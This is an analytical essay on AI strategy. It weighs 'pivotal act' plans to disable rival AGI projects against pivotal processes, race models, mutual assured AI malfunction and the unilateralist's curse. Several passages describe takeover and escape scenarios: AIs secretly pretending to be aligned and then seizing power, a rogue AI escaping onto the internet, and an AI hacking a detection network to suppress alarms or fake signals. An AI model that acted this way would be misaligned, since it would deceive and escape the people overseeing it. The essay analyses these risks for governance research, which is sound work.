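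A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. They also hope powerful people will agree early, while they still do not know which of them could take over. This is a good reason to set the rules now, but it gets weaker as one project pulls ahead and its leaders begin to see that they would win.

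Their advice conflicts with the pivotal plan. They recommend avoiding a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because nobody outside would have the skill to audit it, it would have no competitors and less reason to share its abilities, and every government system would depend on it. They accept that centralisation could reduce racing and make it easier to protect models from theft. For the most dangerous abilities, they suggest a compromise in which several branches of government oversee the work but the public has no access. If a pivotal project adopted this, it would look much less like a small group saving the world in secret, and its overseers might refuse to let it act.

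The report warns that people could attempt a coup with AIs that, without their knowledge, are only pretending to be aligned. If the coup succeeded, the AIs might then take power for themselves. In that case, a benevolent dictator who relied on such AIs would have caused the disaster the dictatorship was supposed to prevent.

### A system with no ruler

Peterson and colleagues propose keeping power dispersed. They describe civilisation as an existing superintelligence, made up of people, companies, states and machines that make requests of one another. It has no overall goal, but people usually enter a voluntary exchange only if they expect to gain, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, towards changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. They would rather strengthen this tendency than replace it with goals written by a few designers.

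They then use the premise of the benevolent-dictator argument against it. If the builders of the first AGI can control it well enough to make it serve humanity, they can also stop it from taking over, and they should use that control to distribute many AI systems to different owners, none of them able to dominate the others. This is a persuasive reply to people who plan to build a benevolent sovereign, but it is less useful if the builders cannot control the AI well, because every additional system then adds another chance of failure.

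For nanotechnology, one proposal revives Drexler's idea of an active shield, a network of defensive devices that detects attacks and responds. Automated monitors would watch both the world and one another, and would reveal information to people only when something met criteria agreed in advance. If a monitor malfunctioned, the others would take physical action against it. Anyone could inspect the designs, and all parties would switch the system on at the same time.

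They cite ThinThread, an experimental surveillance program at the US National Security Agency, as an early attempt at this kind of privacy. It encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system without these protections. The example shows that such a system can be built, but also that whoever runs it can remove the safeguards.

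This system might not stop a single defector from building dangerous AI. Five independent monitors that each miss a project 10% of the time would all miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if they share a flaw that makes all of them fail 1% of the time, the system will miss at least one project in 100. Someone would also have to define dangerous AI research precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, and update the definition as methods changed. Peterson and colleagues themselves point to the illegal drug trade, which survives on a huge scale despite decades of policing.

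The network would also hold what they call "an effective monopoly of force". That makes it something like a singleton, close to Bostrom's example of a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. The main difference from a dictatorship is that no person would command it, which is a major advantage but leaves open who may change the rules. If nobody can, any mistakes in the rules become permanent, but a small group with that power would become the ruler.

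A more dispersed system, without a monopoly of force, would have to rely on defenders surviving whatever a defector built. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that spreading technology could help preserve checks on power, and that progress could even improve stability in fields where defence has the advantage. Where attack has the advantage, though, spreading the technology adds potential attackers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold decision-makers to account and challenge their decisions.

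The active shield has another weakness, which Peterson and colleagues admit they cannot easily fix. Engineers could probably design the shield long before anyone could build it. As the time to build it approached, each side would have a reason to attack first, for fear that another might finish early and attack. The major powers could avoid this by switching the system on together, but only if they trusted one another enough to wait. Governments that could agree to that could probably also agree to stop building dangerous AI.

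## Does planning a unilateral act make matters worse?

A shield against nanotechnology could give each side a reason to attack before another side finished building one. A company that plans to disable every other AI project could frighten its rivals in the same way, years before it could carry out the plan. Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does harm even if nobody acts on it.

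### Critch's critique

Critch had heard one argument from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware, for instance with nanotechnology that targets GPUs, or with drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) devices, which disable electronics.

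He accepts both premises, although he would rather say that "the world" lets the other projects continue, because the first group is not the only one that could stop them. He rejects the conclusion because a group with AGI does not have to use it against its rivals. It can show outsiders what AI can do and get their help with regulation. Wentworth made the comparison with gain-of-function research in reply to this claim.

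Some of the people Critch met were exaggerating and, when he pressed them, said they did not want a laboratory to melt every chip factory. But at least a dozen meant it. He wanted to discourage the jokes too, because they could alarm anyone who took them literally.

Critch objects to methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples are hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get competitors shut down, and threatening competitors after a show of power. None of these has to injure anyone directly, and the media campaign would work through the law.

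He expects such a project to have internal problems. It would have to hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and these people would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions. As the project grew, its members would know one another less well and might start to distrust colleagues with more conventional opinions, who could turn against the plan. If the project got a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence, and might act rashly.

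Other companies would also have reason to hurry and take more risks if they expected the winner to disable everyone else, because coming second would mean losing all influence over the future and any chance to try their own ideas about safety. They might also fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and physically hurt them. Secrecy would not solve this, since employees who changed jobs would take their knowledge of the plan with them.

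These are predictions, and Critch gives no historical cases, but one episode fits them. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that the organisation's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that some of the company's founders feared a takeover by a rival. But DeepMind had not announced any such plan, so rivals may suspect a company of wanting to take over whether or not it does.

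### Pivotal processes

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one recklessly. He would prefer EMPs to explosives because they do less damage to everything else. But he opposes AGI companies planning to build these tools. Having an AGI prescribe or carry out the attack would add the danger that it was deceiving its makers.

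Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he described what he wanted instead. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines the network of EMP emitters against rogue AI with a much more secure internet. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies shared the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory.

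Critch concedes that results are usually harder to get when many institutions have to cooperate, and he does not predict that they will succeed. But he thinks a process involving many institutions would be safer because it changes the world one piece at a time. He also thinks it would be more practical in this case, because nobody would alarm others by preparing to change the whole world alone, and no laboratory would have to recruit developers who think like "villains", a word he takes from Wentworth. An executive who hired such people would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

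In his reply, Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague, and that it would need force too. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

Other readers found more practical problems. One thought that non-nuclear EMP weapons still rely on explosive warheads, so the immune system would be a network of missiles that fire automatically. If it wrongly detected rogue AI in Russia or China, it would attack a nuclear power. Some existing devices use microwaves instead of explosives, but firing one into another country could still start a war.

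A rogue AI might also hack the network. It could suppress the alarm while it moved to shielded computers, or fake a signal showing that the emitters had fired. The commenter who raised the problem of missiles argued that engineers can make systems effectively impossible to hack by using unchangeable code, several computers that check one another and very few outside connections. That is reasonable for a satellite, but a detector of rogue AI has to examine large amounts of outside data, and its owners have to update it as AI changes.

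The technical problems are no reason to prefer a unilateral act, since a company that built the network alone would face all of them too. Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal process would still need coercion. But if governments had agreed in advance on who could fire the emitters and when, they would have less reason to fear a surprise attack by one company, and most of Critch's predictions depend on that fear.

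### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model in 2016 that helps explain why fear of losing is dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

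Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. They do not care who wins if e is 0, but consider losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected value is s(1 − e). So it will cut its safety and overtake when

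s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which is the same as

s > Δ/e

Therefore, if the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, the other team has a reason to overtake. The table shows what happens when Δ is 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

A plan to disable the losers' computers makes losing worse, so it raises e. If it raised e from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%, even if nobody attacked.

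Surprisingly, more information can also raise the chance of disaster in the model. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and e is 0.8. If the teams know neither capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 62.5%. If they know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 75%, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

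The figures are invented, and real developers cannot choose their level of risk so precisely. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI determines the outcome. A unilateral act would help make that assumption true, since the winner would stop all the other projects.

A forum user proposed a simpler game that shows how this changes the labs' incentives. Two equally capable labs each decide whether to speed up. Suppose that speeding up has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, worth −1 to each. The lab that gets the first safe AI gains 1 and the other gets 0. If neither speeds up, both get 0. Neither lab wants to speed up first, because its expected payoff would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

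If one lab starts anyway, the other's choice depends on whether the first AI will settle everything:

| | Expected value of holding back | Expected value of joining the race |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI stops all others | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Both labs finish their AIs | −0.6 | −0.76 |

If the first AI stops all others, there is only one gamble, and joining the race gives a lab an even chance of winning. If both labs finish, joining adds a second gamble with its own 60% risk, so the lab does better to hold back. A credible plan for a unilateral act would remove this reason for restraint, and two labs that both wanted to wait could end up racing because each feared the other had started.

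The plan makes a race more likely, but it lowers the risk if both labs would have raced anyway. With the same numbers, a winner that stops the other lab limits the risk to 60%, whereas the risk would reach 84% if both labs took the gamble.

One of Critch's critics thought companies already have so many reasons to race that an intention to carry out a pivotal act adds little. Recent history supports this claim about companies, since money and prestige have been enough to make them compete. The critic added that an aligned AGI might try to prevent a catastrophe whatever its makers had planned, because the end of the world would interfere with almost any long-term task. Rivals would then have reason to fear a successful lab even if it had renounced unilateral acts.

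### Is joint action any likelier to work?

Wentworth accepted that aiming for a unilateral act would cause problems, but he thought the important question was whether it would lower the chance of extinction more than aiming for joint action would. He complained that Critch never compared the two. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the preparation for it, and that nobody can build such a project without causing fear and panic along the way.

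Wentworth replied that the comparison still mattered, and that his estimate of a "multiple orders of magnitude" advantage for a unilateral attempt already allowed for such reactions. That is a very strong claim, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so a hundredfold advantage means joint action has at most a 1% chance of success. If the unilateral act has a 10% chance, joint action has at most 0.1%. Anyone who gives governments even a 5% chance of arranging an effective halt has to reject Wentworth's figure.

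One commenter described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would not need political support, and somebody who already ruled the world would not need the AI, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this framing because the debate had treated the two as alternatives.

In practice the two can also be hard to tell apart. Another participant pointed out that a lab might have to demonstrate something very threatening before governments would listen. The lab might also use AI to persuade them, by means ranging from ordinary lobbying to secretly controlling their decisions. At some point along that range, the governments would no longer be making the decision themselves.

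### Should people stop talking about it?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to shunning people who think a pivotal act is necessary. He argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, treating the subject as shameful means nobody will have examined the options if the need arises, and a lab may rush into a bad plan. He wanted people to discuss particular acts openly, assign probabilities, and look for ones that are less destructive than burning all GPUs and easier to align an AI for.

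Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer": a project can be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it can make a disaster less likely overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration held up COVID tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. A process with many participants might likewise make a project less likely to cause a disaster, but slow it so much that somebody else caused one first. He expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without such a process, so he is reluctant to add any step that does not help with alignment.

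Another participant gave a planned pivotal act only a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. In this person's experience, the alignment researchers on these forums took sudden, decisive acts seriously and dismissed gradual measures as naive, which was the opposite of the prejudice that worried Bensinger. This participant and Bensinger also disagreed about how abruptly AI would change, much as Yudkowsky and Christiano did.

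Critch and Bensinger may disagree less than they seem to. Most of the harms Critch describes come from a company adopting the plan, hiring for it and becoming known for it. A researcher who publishes an analysis of possible acts does not threaten anyone's data centre. Readers might still mistake the analysis for a plan, especially if the researcher works for an AI company.

### Acting only if the chance comes

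The writer Scott Alexander proposed a compromise. He agreed that people should probably not found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but he thought a good group that unexpectedly finds itself able to carry one out should perhaps do so. By then the group would have learned that others will probably have such a powerful AI soon, since it has one itself, and that existing regulation is too weak to stop them, since nobody stopped the group from building its own.

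Alexander did not think a norm of this kind would speed up the race. He argued that people who want to seize power will do so regardless of the norm, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good group to act. That argument holds if good groups recognise one another, but the history of AI companies gives little reason to expect them to. Some of OpenAI's founders distrusted the head of DeepMind, and some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Rivals would also know about the norm, and might fear a company that was prepared to act almost as much as one that planned to.

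Alexander was more worried that a group would act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He saw deciding when to act as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and asked whether there was any reason to expect groups to err in a particular direction.

There is one, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can act alone, the decision belongs to whichever group is most optimistic about acting. Suppose ten groups could carry out the act and it would in fact do more harm than good. If each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead, the chance that at least one does is

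1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Even if each group is careful and unbiased, the act will still probably happen. The danger is smaller if only one or two groups are ever able to act, or if a group has to convince others before it acts.

### Mutual sabotage

Governments would have even more reason than companies to fear such a project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that governments would attack the project before it succeeded. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack one another because each could destroy the other in return.

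Suppose one state makes an all-out bid for dominance through AI. If it loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", which would let it overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and decide their fate. Either outcome threatens the rivals, so they have a reason to sabotage the project even if they do not believe that AI is hard to align. They could secretly degrade its training runs, hack its data centres or bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if every state expects this sabotage, none will dare to make such a bid.

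"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. It recommends that they make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Hendrycks has also argued against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals could easily find its data centres and many of the researchers it needed would not get security clearances.

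If this is right, an openly planned unilateral act would probably fail long before the AI was ready. It might also start a war.

Critics doubt that sabotage is reliable enough. Nuclear retaliation works as a threat because an attacker cannot expect to destroy every submarine and missile. By contrast, a state could bury its AI cluster, disconnect it from outside networks or spread the work over many sites. One critic estimated that a cyberattack would disable a data centre for days or weeks at most. If a rival managed four attacks a year and each stopped work for three weeks, the project would lose 12 weeks out of 52, less than a quarter of its time. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but a government would have to be much surer of the danger before bombing a nuclear power.

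A government planning a unilateral act would also have to know when to carry it out. From outside, a cluster close to superintelligence may look the same as one still catching up with commercial chatbots. The government may therefore start a war over a cluster that posed no threat, or wait for proof until it is too late to act. Another critic objected that Hendrycks and colleagues present a policy they favour as something that will happen anyway, which could make governments more likely to adopt it.

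In the race model, knowing more about rivals increased the risk, but the teams could not stop one another. When rivals can stop one another, the inspections that MAIM needs may also reassure a government that its rival is not making a bid for dominance, so that it doesn't need to race or attack.

MAIM is less suited to the narrow version of the plan. A project that used a modest AI to design molecular machines might not need an enormous data centre, and could look like ordinary chemistry from the outside. Rivals would find it harder to sabotage such a project or to be sure that none existed. If they knew that a state intended to gain control through nanotechnology but could not find the project, they might attack the wrong laboratories or start projects of their own.

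### Comparing the odds

A simple calculation shows why people who agree about the difficulty of a unilateral act can disagree about whether to attempt one. Let g be the chance of a good future if nobody makes the attempt, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of a good future is b after a success and f after a failure. With an attempt, the overall chance is

s·b + (1 − s)·f

If b is greater than f, this is better than g only if

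s > (g − f) / (b − f)

The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

| | g | f | b | s must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 2% | 50% | about 6% |

The optimist would lose 20 percentage points by failing and gain 20 by succeeding, so the attempt improves the odds only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail. The pessimist would lose only three points and could gain 45. If both think the attempt has a 20% chance of success, the optimist expects it to lower the chance of a good future from 50% to 38%, while the pessimist expects it to raise the chance from 5% to nearly 12%.

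The value of g has to include the best alternative, such as a treaty or a pivotal process. If the pessimist raises g from 5% to 12% because governments might act, and leaves the other numbers alone, the bar rises from about 6% to 21%. Even a small improvement in the prospects for joint action can therefore change a pessimist's answer, which is why Wentworth's later admission that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work matters.

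This calculation applies to a group that is already able to act. A group that is deciding whether to plan an act has to consider that it will probably never get the chance, while its plan may frighten rivals and damage cooperation from the beginning. Let q be the chance that it gets into a position to act, and h the amount by which its planning lowers the chance of a good future if it doesn't. Planning is worthwhile only if

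q × (s·b + (1 − s)·f − g) > (1 − q) × h

With the pessimist's original numbers, where s is 20% and q is 10%, the left side is 0.1 × 0.066, or 0.0066. Planning then does more harm than good if h is above about 0.7 percentage points, meaning that it lowers the chance of a good future from 5% to less than 4.3%. So even a strong pessimist who would carry out the act given the chance could have good reason not to build a project around it.

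A group that had never thought about the act would probably do it worse, as Bensinger fears. If lack of preparation halved its chance of success to 10%, acting would give the pessimist about a 7% chance of a good future, which is still better than 5% but much worse than the 12% a prepared group could expect. Independent researchers could do some of that preparation without any AI company adopting the plan.
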